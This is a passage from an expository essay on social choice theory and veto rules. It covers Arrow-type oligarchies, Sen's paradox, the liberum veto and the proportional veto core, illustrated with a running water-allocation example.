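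*Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) makes this possible by separating indifference from incomparability. The group is indifferent between two plans if it judges them equally good, and the plans are incomparable if it has reached no judgment about them. Eisermann then classifies every rule for three or more options that satisfies independence, unanimity and transitivity. Unanimity here means that the group ranks x at least as high as y whenever everyone in it does.

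Except for a trivial rule that treats all options as equal, each of these rules has an oligarchy, a group whose members can impose an option when they all prefer it and can each veto an option alone. The group may be one person, a few people, or the whole population.

To see how an oligarchy arises, suppose that the farms can impose a plan together with either the village or the town. Let the farms rank A over B over C, the village C over A over B, and the town B over C over A. The farms and the village then make the group rank A above B, and the farms and the town make it rank B above C. By transitivity, the group must rank A at least as high as C, although only the farms prefer A to C. The other conditions imply that the farms can do the same for any pair of plans.

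Whenever two groups can each impose a plan, the people who belong to both can therefore impose one alone. This rules out majority rule. If any two of the three parties could impose a plan, so could any one party, and then so could a group with no members, which is possible only under the trivial rule.

A small oligarchy excludes most people, but a large one often reaches no decision. Requiring equal treatment leads to frequent indecision because, apart from the trivial rule, the only rule in the classification that treats everyone alike gives everyone a veto. Bossert and colleagues find that someone still has a veto when they replace transitivity with a weaker ban on cycles. If there are at least as many options as people, and the rule satisfies their other conditions, someone can stop the group from ranking y at least as high as x just by preferring x.

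There may be further tiers below the oligarchy. The clearest case is Eisermann's lexicographic voting rule, which uses a chain of groups, each contained in the next. If everyone in the smallest group is indifferent, the decision passes to the next group.

The chain alone does not determine what happens when only some members of a tier are indifferent. Suppose the village and the farms share the first tier, the village prefers A to B, and the farms are indifferent. Under the standard lexicographic rule, A wins. Under what Eisermann calls the strong version, A wins unless the town prefers B, which makes the two plans incomparable. There are also mixed rules, under which the village could decide alone when the farms are indifferent, but the town could block the farms when the village is indifferent.

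A constitution would therefore have to specify not only the tiers but also whether an abstention leaves the decision to the other members of the tier or brings in the tier below. Eisermann proves that one can describe every rule in his classification by listing, for each set of people who might be indifferent, the smallest group whose agreement then settles the matter.

If the group must rank every pair of options, an oligarchy can have only one member, Arrow's dictator, because two members would leave a pair unranked whenever they disagreed about it. Naming the dictator does not fully specify the rule, because the dictator may be indifferent. *Representations of Binary Decision Rules by Generalized Decisiveness Structures* (Ferejohn and Fishburn, 1977) gives an example in which the group prefers a to b, b to c and c to a whenever the dictator is indifferent among all three.

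Eisermann shows that ruling out such cases leaves only rules that follow an ordered list of dictators. The first person decides, the second breaks the first person's ties, the third breaks any that remain, and so on. If all three parties in the water example are on the list, there are six possible rules, one for each order. Eisermann regards the arbitrary choice of order as the only unfair feature of these rules. The water authority would have a reason to put the village first, since the village could lose something it cannot recover. But this reason comes from outside the theory, because the parties' rankings don't show how badly each could be hurt.

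### Why the veto spreads beyond one category

Blau and Deb assume neutrality, but Eisermann proves that any rule satisfying independence, unanimity and transitivity must be neutral when there are at least three options. As the first section noted, independence by itself allows a rule to treat different pairs of options differently. Under such a rule, the village could have a veto over C, with its 5% risk, and none over B. Unanimity and transitivity rule out this difference in treatment, so it can't be used to avoid Blau and Deb's result if the rule must meet all three conditions.

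The water plans illustrate the main step of the proof. Suppose the village can prevent C from beating A by ranking A above C, and the authority wants to deny the village the same power over B.

1. Imagine that everyone is indifferent between B and C. By unanimity, the group is too.
2. Let the village prefer A to both of them, while the farms and the town prefer both of them to A. The village uses its veto, so C does not beat A.
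3. If B beat A, then C would have to beat A as well, because the group ranks B and C as equals and its preferences are transitive. So B does not beat A.
4. By independence, only people's rankings of A and B affect the group's ranking of A and B. B therefore cannot beat A whenever the village prefers A and the others prefer B, whatever anyone thinks of C.

The village can now block B as well as C. The same argument works with another plan in A's place, so the village's power extends to every pair of plans. In this example, a veto meant to prevent a 5% risk also lets the village insist on A over B. Doing so would save the village 0.05 million a year in expected losses and cost the farms and the town 9 million.

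The power to impose an option spreads in a similar way. The 2014 paper *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* proves, as a step towards Arrow's result, that a group that is decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair.

The first step is the easiest to question, because nobody at the farms would be indifferent between a joint gain of 10 million and one of 14 million. The proof uses such a case because the theory requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* rejects limiting elections to convenient combinations, because a constitution can hardly cancel an election when the ballots form an awkward pattern. That objection has less force for a water authority with three parties whose interests are well known. But a rule designed only for those interests might fail if they changed, for example because the town found another source of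 water.

Giving up unanimity would also allow a rule to treat some options differently from others. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) shows that the options can then fall into blocks with a fixed order, so that the authority always ranks D, A and B above C. This would be a ban on C rather than a veto, because the village could not waive it in return for compensation, and C would lose even if all three parties wanted C.

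A ban also wouldn't settle the choice among D, A and B. Within a block of two options, the parties could use any rule, including majority voting. According to *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, the group's ranking within larger blocks still follows one person's preferences or reverses them.

Packel notes that neutrality still follows even if transitivity is relaxed slightly to cover only the group's strict preferences, provided the rule satisfies independence and a strong form of the Pareto principle. This form requires the group to prefer x to y if at least one person does and nobody prefers y to x.

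Acyclicity is a still weaker requirement, and it leaves more room for a category veto. Blair and Pollak (1982) show in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* that when there are more options than people, someone must be able to veto at least a critical number of pairs of options, but not necessarily all of them.

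## Vetoes confined to a category: Sen's paradox and the spread of blocking power

If a rule only has to be acyclic, not fully transitive, it can treat some pairs of options differently from others, so it could give each party power over only its own category of decisions. The economist Amartya Sen showed that even two very small powers of this kind can conflict.

### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagined two people, now usually called Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. Each man is decisive over whether he reads the book or nobody does. The Pareto principle settles the choice between Prude reading it and Lewd reading it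 in favor of Prude, because both men prefer that.

| Comparison | Who settles it | Result if each man is decisive | Result if each man has only a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads or nobody reads | Prude | Nobody reads | Undecided |
| Lewd reads or nobody reads | Lewd | Lewd reads | Undecided |
| Prude reads or Lewd reads | Both agree | Prude reads | Prude reads |

In the third column, each of the three options loses to another. Sen proved that any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and makes at least two people decisive over one pair each will produce such a cycle for some combination of preferences. His proof does not assume neutrality or independence, so writing a constitution that treats options differently does not avoid the result.

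Parties that care only about their own safety and money can produce the same cycle as the two men, who each care about what the other reads. Suppose the water authority can release no water, release it, or release it and build a treatment plant that protects the village and is paid for by everyone. The village ranks no release first, then release with the plant, then release alone. The farms and the town rank release alone first, but the plant costs them more than the water is worth, so they rank no release second and release with the plant last.

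Suppose the village decides whether a release needs a plant, and the farms decide between release alone and no release. The village chooses release with the plant over release alone, and the farms choose release alone over no release. But all three parties prefer no release to release with the plant, so every option loses to another.

The cycle has the same origin as the veto theorems of the previous section. *Acyclic social choice from finite sets* (Banks, 1995) derives both Sen's paradox and Blau and Deb's theorem from an earlier result by Ferejohn and Fishburn. *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation* (Barberà, 2003) obtains Arrow's and Sen's results from a single theorem, and traces them to a tension between deciding each pair of options separately and keeping those decisions consistent with one another.

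### What changes if the powers are only vetoes

A veto lets Prude stop "Prude reads" from beating "nobody reads", but it does not let him make "nobody reads" win. If the rule leaves two options unranked whenever the two men disagree about them, the cycle disappears, as the last column of the table shows. "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" are then both unbeaten, and the group has no way to choose between them.

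The default therefore stands. If the book is on the shelf, nobody reads it, which is Prude's favourite outcome and Lewd's least favourite. If Lewd is already reading it, both men agree to pass it to Prude. Prude would then like to move from "Prude reads" to "nobody reads", but Lewd can refuse, so Prude's own veto is useless to him. In the treatment-plant example, vetoes leave both "release alone" and "no release" unbeaten, so the authority releases nothing. The farms keep a veto in their own category but get no water.

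This way out also depends on not requiring full transitivity. If the group had to count each undecided comparison as a tie, "Prude reads" would tie with "nobody reads", which would tie with "Lewd reads". Transitivity would then make "Prude reads" tie with "Lewd reads", although both men prefer "Prude reads". *Limited Rights as Partial Veto and Sen's Impossibility Theorem* discusses weakening rights into vetoes in this way.

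### Waivers, private choices and meddlesome preferences

One reply to Sen is that people can waive their rights. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a right should not apply when using it would leave its holder worse off. Prude can insist on "nobody reads" over "Prude reads", but Lewd can then insist on "Lewd reads" over "nobody reads". That leaves Prude with the outcome he likes least, so he is better off waiving his right and reading the book.

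Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage that calls this outcome the two men's "joint first preference". The description is wrong because Prude's first preference is for nobody to read the book. The Pareto principle only ranks his reading it above Lewd's reading it. The case for a deal depends on Lewd reading the book if there is no deal.

The deal is also hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather stop reading it, so somebody would have to check that he kept reading. Such deals also carry a risk for vulnerable parties. The village could sell its right to a treatment plant, and most villagers might be better off if the payment were large enough. But a village short of money might accept too little, and a majority could waive the protection of neighbours who would never have agreed.

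Robert Nozick replied differently in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that rights do not rank outcomes at all. A right lets its holder fix some feature of the world, and the group chooses only among the possibilities that remain. Suppose each man has his own copy of the book. Whatever the other does, Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, so Lewd reads alone. There is no cycle, because nobody has ranked the outcomes for the group. But both men would have preferred Prude to read alone, so this account of rights gives up the Pareto principle.

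It has an advantage in another case, due to Gibbard, which does not involve the Pareto principle. One person wants to wear the same colour as a colleague, and the colleague wants to wear a different one. If each is decisive between outcomes that differ only in what he wears, the group's preferences form a cycle through all four combinations of two colours. If each simply chooses his own clothes, there is an outcome, though one of them will wish he had chosen differently.

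Shared decisions fit this account badly, because the authority operates one set of gates and everyone shares the same river. The authority could still let the farms decide first whether to release water, and then let the village decide whether the release needs a plant. The farms would expect the village to require the plant, so they would choose no release. This avoids the cycle, but only because the village's power has made the farms' power worthless.

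The group can also limit which preferences count. If it ignores what Prude wants Lewd to do, or what Lewd wants Prude to do, the two men no longer jointly rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". The cycle breaks and Lewd reads the book. But someone then has to judge which preferences are meddlesome, and a strict test would also discard generous ones, such as a townsman's willingness to go without extra water so that the village stays safe. The test would not help with the treatment plant, since every party there is thinking of its own water and money.

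### How many comparisons somebody can veto

Sen's result concerns powers to decide, but vetoes are also hard to confine when there are more options than people. The critical number of vetoes that Blair and Pollak derived applies to any acyclic rule that satisfies independence and the Pareto principle and works for every combination of preferences, even if the rule is not neutral.

In this calculation, the power to stop B from beating A counts separately from the power to stop A from beating B, so *m* options give *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. With *n* people, somebody must have a veto over at least (*m* − *n* + 1)(*m* − 1) of these pairs. For the water authority's four plans and three parties, the minimum is 2 × 3 = 6 pairs out of 12.

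The following rule shows where the number comes from. Suppose A or D can beat another plan if any two of the three parties prefer it, while B or C can beat another plan only if all three do. Each party can then stop B or C from beating any of the other three plans, which gives it a veto over six comparisons and no others.

This rule cannot produce a cycle. A cycle would need all three parties to object to at least one step each, because a party that objected to none would have circular preferences. But only steps won by D or A can have an objector, and each of those has at most one. Since each plan wins at most one step of a cycle, at most two parties can object.

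With three parties, only two plans can have this exemption from individual vetoes. A third exempt plan would leave room for a third objector, and a cycle could form. The number of exempt plans stays at two however many plans are listed, so the vetoes cover a larger share of the list as it grows.

| Plans on the list | Ordered pairs | Pairs that some party can veto, at minimum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
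| 4 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 9,702 | 98% |

A water authority can easily reach 100 plans, for example by varying the size of a release in steps of 1%. The share approaches 100% as the steps get finer.

The theorem does not determine who has all these vetoes. If the village can veto only plan C, its veto covers three ordered pairs, because it stops C from beating A, B or D. The farms or the town must then have vetoes over at least six pairs. A constitution that limits the vulnerable party's veto may therefore leave a stronger party with a wider one.

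The bound is also only a count of comparisons and doesn't measure how important each one is. Most of the 9,702 pairs would involve plans that hardly differ, and the parties might never disagree about many of those pairs.

### Groups, longer lists and slower rules

When voters outnumber options, the vetoes may belong to groups instead of individuals, as in Blau and Deb's theorem. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extends Blair and Pollak's result to such cases too.

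A group can avoid giving any one member a veto by keeping its list of options short. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) states a theorem by Kenjiro Nakamura that gives the exact limit. A set of parties is winning if together they can make one option beat another. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning sets that have no member common to all of them. When individuals' preferences are acyclic, an unbeaten option always exists if and only if the number of options is finite and below the Nakamura number.

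If any two of the three water parties can win, the three possible pairs have no member in common. The Nakamura number is therefore three, and the authority can be sure of an unbeaten plan only if it considers at most two plans. If the village belongs to every winning set, the winning sets always share a member, and a finite list of plans can be any length. But belonging to every winning set amounts to a general veto, so the authority can guarantee an unbeaten plan from any finite list only if it accepts a vetoer.

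Duggan (2016), in *Limits of acyclic voting*, considers rules that respond at least modestly to changes of opinion, so that a tie is broken whenever roughly a third of voters reverse their preference in the same direction. With three or more options, every acyclic rule of this kind that satisfies independence and the Pareto principle makes somebody a weak dictator, who can veto in every comparison.

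The rule that exempts D and A avoids this only by being unresponsive to some changes in preference. Suppose the farms prefer B to C and the other two parties prefer C, so neither plan beats the other. If the town switches to B, two of the three parties prefer B, but the authority is still undecided because the village objects. A protective rule can limit each party's veto to some comparisons, but in those comparisons its result has to stay the same despite quite large shifts of opinion.

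A similar problem arises in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) examines principles that let the well-being of all but one person settle a comparison. Someone who does not exist in one of two outcomes cannot be better or worse off in it, so the comparison rests on the other *n* − 1 people. The paper proves that such principles lead to cycles. A ranking that avoids cycles must sometimes let one person's non-existence block what is better for everyone else.

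The paper's proof still works when the differences in well-being are very small, so the cycles do not depend on extreme cases. The paper suggests that cycles under supermajority rules may be a much more serious problem than they seem when theorists assume that options have no structure and that every pattern of preferences is equally likely.

### Modest vetoes that leave nothing

The vetoes discussed so far apply to comparisons between two options. Many real vetoes rule out an option entirely, and a few reasonable vetoes of this kind can leave no options.

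Suppose each water party may exclude plans that endanger it in one specified way. The village excludes C because of the risk to its drinking water. The farms exclude A and D as too dry. The riverside town excludes B because of a flood risk. No plan remains, although no party has excluded more than half of the plans and each has a reason the others could respect.

If the authority treats D as its default, D takes effect despite the farms' veto. The village and the town are protected as they asked, but the farms still suffer the drought they tried to prevent. A party that objects to the default therefore has less protection in practice than the others, even though all of them have the same power to exclude options.

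Some plan always survives if the shares of the list that are excluded add up to less than one. Here the shares are a quarter, a half and a quarter, which add up to exactly one. Rationing vetoes by group size keeps the total below one.

Vetoes can also accumulate when a body handles many separate proposals over time. Suppose a category covers a share *s* of proposals and its holder blocks a share *q* of those. One holder lets through 1 − *sq* of all proposals, and *k* independent holders with similar categories let through (1 − *sq*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

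| Share covered (*s*) | Share of those blocked (*q*) | Passed by 1 holder | Passed by 3 holders | Passed by 10 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 97.5% | 93% | 78% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

When each holder can veto within a fifth of proposals, the effect seems modest with one holder or three, but with ten, nearly two-thirds of proposals fail. Only the product of *s* and *q* matters, so a holder that doubles the size of its category blocks as many proposals as one that vetoes twice as often within it. With three holders, stretching each category from 20% to 40% of proposals lowers the share that passes from 73% to 51%.

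The formula assumes that holders object independently of one another. If ten holders each block 10% of proposals, 90% pass when they all object to the same ones, and none pass when their objections never overlap. The 35% in the table lies between these extremes. When parties have opposed interests, the share that passes tends to be nearer zero. For the four water plans, independence would predict that 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 28%, survive, which is about one plan, but none does.

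Proposals are also bundled together. If a budget contains five proposals and a veto on any one of them blocks the whole budget, only 21% of budgets get past three holders from the middle row. Holders also bargain, so a party may block a harmless proposal to win a concession on something else, which raises *q* for reasons unrelated to the party's category.

Officials may respond in the opposite way, by dropping any proposal they expect a veto holder to block. The record would then contain few vetoes, even though the threat of a veto had stopped many proposals. A low count of vetoes is therefore weak evidence that a veto is harmless, unless one also knows what was never proposed.

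### The liberum veto

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, *s* was 100% and every legislator was a holder. Each deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, represented a region, and all nobles were equal in principle, so overruling even one region seemed to violate political equality. In the early 17th century the damage was limited, because colleagues often persuaded or intimidated objectors into giving way, and an objection struck down only a single law. At the Sejm of 1611, for example, some resolutions fell and others passed.

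From the middle of the seventeenth century, an objection to any item voided everything the session had adopted, on the theory that its laws formed a single whole. In 1669 a deputy from Kyiv broke up a session in Kraków before it had finished its work. In 1688 the Sejm dissolved before it had chosen its presiding officer.

Between 1573 and 1763 the Sejm met about 150 times, and 53 of those sessions passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these failures, about a fifth of all sessions, to the liberum veto. The share of sessions that passed laws fell steeply late in the period. Under Augustus II (1697–1733), 8 of 18 sessions passed laws. In the roughly 30 years around the reign of his successor, Augustus III, only one did.

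Such a collapse can happen even when each deputy is unlikely to object. In a chamber of 150 members who each had an independent 1% chance of ending the session, only 22% of sessions would survive. The real Sejm was more exposed, because Russia and Prussia wanted the Commonwealth weak and bribed deputies to use their vetoes. They needed to bribe only one member, rather than a whole faction, to end a session.

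The Commonwealth eventually tried to remedy this failure by restricting the veto. Some sessions met as "confederations", in which the veto did not apply. Reforms in 1764–66 introduced majority voting on less crucial matters, including most economic and tax questions, which confined the veto to more crucial ones. Conservatives with foreign support defended the remaining veto, but the constitution of May 1791 abolished it. Russia and Prussia took much of the country's territory in 1793, and the state ceased to exist in 1795.

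Many historians regard the veto as a major cause of that decline, though powerful neighbours and weak kings also contributed. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč does credit it with restraining the monarchy and helping to preserve religious tolerance while much of Europe was fighting over religion. But the veto belonged to nobles, already the most powerful people in the country, and it harmed everyone who needed a working government.

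### Vetoes that lower a score

A graded veto softens the all-or-nothing effect by making an option less attractive as it approaches a limit. *Veto Values in Group Decision Making within MAUT*, by Jiménez-Martín, Sabio and Mateos, gives the example of a couple buying a home. One partner rejects anything smaller than 40 square metres and the other anything smaller than 60. The method excludes homes of up to 40 square metres and marks down those between 40 and 60, instead of excluding everything under 60.

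The score of an option is *v* × (*w*₁*u*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂*d*₂ + …). Each *u* is the option's value on one criterion, such as size or price, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The factor *d* rises from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper one, so a home of 50 square metres keeps half its value for size. The factor *v* is 0 if the option falls in an excluded range on any criterion, and 1 otherwise.

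The method still has a sharp cutoff. A home of 40 square metres scores zero overall. A home of 41 square metres loses almost all its value for size but keeps full credit for price, location and age, so it could rank first.

The method of Jiménez-Martín and colleagues also gives the full veto to the wrong people for protecting a minority. It ranks decision makers by importance, and only the most important can exclude an option. The others' limits only lower an option's score. In their worked case, with five decision makers and criteria scored from 0 to 100, the three most important exclude anything that scores 25 or less on the first criterion. The other two set their limits at 27 and 30. An option that scores 27 stays in and keeps half its value on that criterion. If importance followed population, the village would be in the lower group, so the authority would have to assign full vetoes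 by vulnerability instead.

Suppose the authority does this and reduces each plan's total according to the risk to the village. A plan keeps its full total up to a risk of 1% and loses all of it at 9%, and the share it loses rises steadily in between. C, with a risk of 5%, is halfway, so its total falls from 11.5 million to 5.75 million and B wins with 9.9 million. A plan with a risk of 1.01% would lose only about 0.1% of its total, so a tiny disagreement over the measured risk no longer decides whether the village is protected.

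Each plan's score depends only on its own features, so these scores cannot produce a cycle, and removing D from the list does not change how A compares with B. The rule avoids the theorems about rankings by using the sizes of the gains and risks, which those theorems leave out. But this also means that large enough gains for other people can again outweigh the risk to the village. If C's sum rose above 19.8 million, C would win even after the reduction, and the village would face a 5% risk that an outright veto would have prevented.

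A veto's strength can depend on public support instead of risk. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose an "approval-weighted" veto that weakens as more people approve of an option. A group can block an option that none of its members approves if the group's size, divided by the number of people who do approve, is larger than one minus the share of options that every member of the group ranks higher.

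The 200 villagers all rank three of the four plans above C, so the fraction is a quarter. They could block C if fewer than 800 people approved of it. If the rule divided by the whole population of 10,200 instead, they could never block C on their own. But if all 10,000 people in the farms and the town approve of C, the villagers' objection fails under both versions. This form of grading helps a small group only when few other people approve of the plan.

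Larger groups benefit most. A majority can always block an option it disapproves of under the approval-weighted version, but not always under the version that divides by the whole population. Dong and colleagues compared the two on 60 test cases built from a survey in which 301 people stated priorities for allocating donated kidneys. In every case, the version that divides by the whole population accepted at least one option that fewer than half the people approved of, while the approval-weighted version never did.

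Hervé Moulin proved that veto power proportional to group size is the most that groups can have if at least one option must always survive. The approval-weighted veto gives them slightly more, so it can sometimes exclude every option. Dong and colleagues allow for this because they are asking which options a society accepts, and the answer may be none. The water authority would still have to operate its gates, so it would need a rule for what to do when every option is vetoed.

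## Vetoes rationed by group size: the proportional veto core

If a group has fewer vetoes in total than there are options, at least one option always survives. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) describes a procedure based on this fact, called voting by veto, which the economist Dennis Mueller devised in 1978. Each of *n* people proposes a level of spending on a public good, and the status quo is one more option, for *n* + 1 in total. Each person in turn then strikes out one option, and the group adopts the one that remains.

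Everybody can avoid the outcome they like least, which was Mueller's aim. People also have a reason to propose something the others would accept, because the others will probably strike out a selfish proposal.

The water authority has three parties and four plans, one of which (D) is the status quo, so the procedure fits. The village strikes out C. Whichever of the farms and the town goes first strikes out D, and the other strikes out A. B is left whatever the order of turns. D has no special protection as the default, so the village can block C but can't insist on the status quo.

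The procedure works only when there is exactly one more option than voters, and the order of turns can affect the outcome. Suppose two voters both rank c last but disagree about a and b. The first voter uses their veto on c, and the second can then veto the first voter's favourite.

### Moulin's formula

Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, extended the idea to groups of voters and to lists of any length. With *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *t* voters can block

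⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1

options. The brackets mean "rounded up", so the result is the largest whole number strictly below *mt*/*n*. The word "strictly" prevents the trap described in the previous section, where three parties' exclusions added up to exactly the whole list. With three parties and three plans, *mt*/*n* is exactly 1 for each party. If each could block one plan, nothing might remain, so the formula gives each party no veto on its own.

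A group blocks an option c if there is a set of options that every member prefers to c, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set, including c. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no group blocks. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which applies the core in machine learning, shows that this definition of blocking is equivalent to a simpler test, in which a group blocks c if its share of the voters plus the share of the options that all its members prefer to c is more than 1.

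Suppose 60 voters rank a over b over c, and 40 rank c over b over a. The 60 prefer two of the three options to c. Their share of the voters plus the share of options they prefer is 0.6 + 0.67, which is more than 1, so they block c. The 40 block a in the same way, with 0.4 + 0.67. Neither group can block b, because the 60 prefer only a to it (0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93) and the 40 prefer only c (0.4 + 0.33 = 0.73). The rule therefore selects b, whereas a majority vote would have chosen a.

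Whether b is the better choice depends on what the options are. *Computing the proportional veto core* discusses a similar split between 60 and 40 voters. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for the majority's favourite, because 60% of the public would keep opposing anyone else. But if they are terms for ending an armed conflict, the majority's favourite is unlikely to stop the violence.

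The result for the water plans depends on whether the authority counts the three parties equally or counts people. The table gives the sum for the group with the strongest objection to each plan.

| Plan | Group that objects | Share of plans it prefers | Sum, counting parties | Sum, counting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Farms and town | 3/4 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| A | Farms and town | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.48 |
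| B | Farms and town | 1/4 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| C | Village | 3/4 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

If the parties count equally, only plan B stays below 1, so it is the only plan in the core. If people count equally, the core contains only plan C.

### Why the core is never empty

A version of Moulin's token procedure for choosing from the core also shows that the core is never empty. Each voter gets *m* tokens and each option gets *n* lives. The voters take turns in any order, using each token to remove one life from the option they rank lowest among those with lives left. There are *mn* tokens and *mn* lives, so they run out together. Let c be the option that loses the last life.

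If a group of *t* voters could block c, all its members would prefer some set of options to c, and fewer than *mt*/*n* options would lie outside that set. While c still had a life, no member would have spent a token on an option they preferred to it, so all *mt* of the group's tokens must have gone to options outside the set. But those options have *n* lives each, so fewer than *mt* in total. The group would have removed more lives than those options had, which is impossible, so no group can block c.

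Finding the whole core by brute force would mean checking every possible group of voters, and 40 voters can form about a trillion groups. *Computing the proportional veto core* gives a method whose running time grows only as a modest power of the numbers of voters and options. It relies on a test for whether an option is in the core. Each voter has an equal share of the total veto to spread over that option and the options they rank below it. The option is in the core exactly when the voters can spread their shares so that every option receives the same amount.

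For plan B, each party has a third to spread and each plan must receive a quarter. The village puts a quarter on C and the remaining twelfth on B. The farms and the town fill A and D and have a sixth left for B, which brings B to a quarter. The division fails for plan C because the village ranks nothing below C and would have to put its whole third there, more than the quarter allowed.

The core often contains several options, so the group still has to choose among them. When voters rank options at random, the core contains on average about half the options in a large electorate, and 35% with three voters and four options. Moulin's token procedure selects one option from the core, but its result can depend on the order of turns. *Computing the proportional veto core* therefore uses "veto by consumption", in which all voters act at once. Each consumes their lowest-ranked remaining option at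 the same speed, and the last option to disappear wins. In the water example, the farms and the town finish D together when the village is halfway through C. They then finish A just as the village finishes C, so B wins.

### A ration of vetoes does not protect a category

When the authority counts people, the 200 villagers are entitled to 4 × 200 / 10,200, or 0.08, of a veto. This rounds up to one, and subtracting one leaves them with no veto. The farms and the town together can block three plans, and C wins. With four plans, a group needs more than a quarter of the people to block one. The villagers could block a single plan only if the list had at least 52.

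Counting parties gives the village its veto, but the veto still depends on how the authority lists the options. Suppose the authority splits C into three variants, C1, C2 and C3, with risks of 4.9%, 5% and 5.1%. The village ranks all three last, with C3 at the bottom, while the farms and the town rank all three first, with C3 at the top.

There are now six plans, so each party can still block only one, while the farms and the town together can block three. The village blocks C3, and the farms and the town block D, A and B. C1 and C2 survive, and the village faces a risk of about 5% whichever the authority adopts. A category veto over risks above 1% would have excluded every variant, however many the authority listed.

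When the parties' rankings are exactly opposed, the village can always exclude roughly the third of the list it ranks lowest. That is enough protection if a quarter of the plans are dangerous, but not if half are. The village can also gain by adding plans. If it splits the safe plan D into three variants instead, A joins B in the core.

Shortening the list can help the other side. If the authority drops A, which it was not going to adopt, three plans remain for three parties, so no party can block a plan alone. C then joins B in the core.

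An absurd proposal can have the same effect. Suppose somebody adds a plan to drain the reservoir, and all three parties rank it last. The village now prefers only three of the five plans to C, so its sum is 0.33 + 0.6, or 0.93, and C is back in the core. Kondratev and Ianovski prove that adding enough such plans expands the core to include every option except those that everybody ranks below the same other option.

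They also show that veto by consumption avoids this problem. All the voters eat the absurd plan first, and then the procedure continues as before, so B still wins. Veto by consumption does not solve the problem of variants, because the farms and the town like C1, C2 and C3. The village would eat C3 and then C2 while the others removed every safe plan, and C1 and C2 would tie.

The opposite problem arises when no plan is dangerous. If C's risk were 0.3%, the village would still rank it last and could still block it, because a rule that uses only rankings gives the village the same veto power in both cases. A category veto would not apply, so the farms and the town would keep the extra 4 million a year.

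### Giving a vulnerable group more weight

The authority could keep the rationing but give some voters a larger ration. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, let each voter and option have its own weight, with each set of weights adding up to 1. A group blocks an option c if its weight, plus the weight of the options all its members prefer to c, is more than 1. At least one option is left unblocked whatever the weights are, so giving one group extra weight cannot cause a deadlock.

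The option that survives then depends on the village's share of the voting weight. C survives if the share is below a quarter, B if it is between a quarter and a half, A if it is between a half and three-quarters, and D if it is above three-quarters.

The village gets past a quarter of the total weight only if each villager counts about 17 times as much as anybody else. In the first section, weighting votes by stakes made each villager count thirty times as much, and C still won. Here the same weights give the village 37.5% of the total, which is enough to block C and leaves B as the only survivor. Extra weight can increase a minority's blocking power under rationed vetoes even when the minority would still lose under majority rule.

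Kizilkaya and Kempe did not design the weights to protect vulnerable groups, so the authority would need its own reason for favouring the village. Macé and Treibich (2021), in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, argue that when groups cooperate voluntarily, those with the least incentive to take part should have more weight than their stakes justify. They add that some groups may even need a veto if nobody can enforce collective decisions. This argument applies well to a country that can walk out of a treaty negotiation but poorly to a village that cannot move away from its river, because the extra weight depends on being able to leave, and vulnerable parties often cannot.

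Weighting the options can solve the problem of variants. Suppose C1, C2 and C3 together carry a quarter of the weight, and A, B and D carry a quarter each. If the three parties count equally, the village's one-third share is now enough to block all three variants, and B is again the only option left.

This makes the ration work much like a category veto, with one of the same difficulties. Somebody has to decide that the three plans are variants of one plan. The farms could argue that C1 is a separate proposal with its own reservoir schedule, and if the authority agreed, the village's protection would shrink.

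### The price of protection

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, measure how much worse off this kind of protection can leave everyone else. They represent voters and options as points in a space, where each voter ranks nearer options above farther ones. The farther the winner is from a voter, the worse the result is for that voter. A voting rule uses only the rankings, not the distances, so it can't always pick the option with the smallest total distance from the voters. Its metric distortion is the highest possible ratio of its winner's total distance to that smallest total.

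Suppose 50 voters prefer a, 50 prefer b, and the rule picks a. The supporters of b might be located at b, while the supporters of a are halfway between the two. If a and b are two units apart, the voters' distances to a add up to 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150, and their distances to b add up to 50. The ratio is 3, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower one.

The rule that Kizilkaya and Kempe study has a setting *k* between 1 and the number of options.

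1. Each voter gives one point to each of their top *k* options.
2. Each voter then casts *k* vetoes, and the vetoes can come in any order. A veto takes one point from the lowest-ranked remaining option of the voter who casts it.
3. If that option has no points left, it is out, and the veto moves up to the voter's next-lowest option.
4. The options still standing at the end win, with ties possible.

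At *k* = 1, first-place votes matter a great deal, because an option without any starts with no points. At *k* = *m*, every option starts with the same number of points, and the possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core. The worst-case distortion is 2 min(*k* + 1, *m*) − 1, which gives the following figures for five options.

| *k* | Group that can always exclude an option all its members rank last | Worst-case distortion |
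|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1/2 of voters | 3 |
| 2 | More than 1/3 | 5 |
| 3 | More than 1/4 | 7 |
| 4 | More than 1/5 | 9 |
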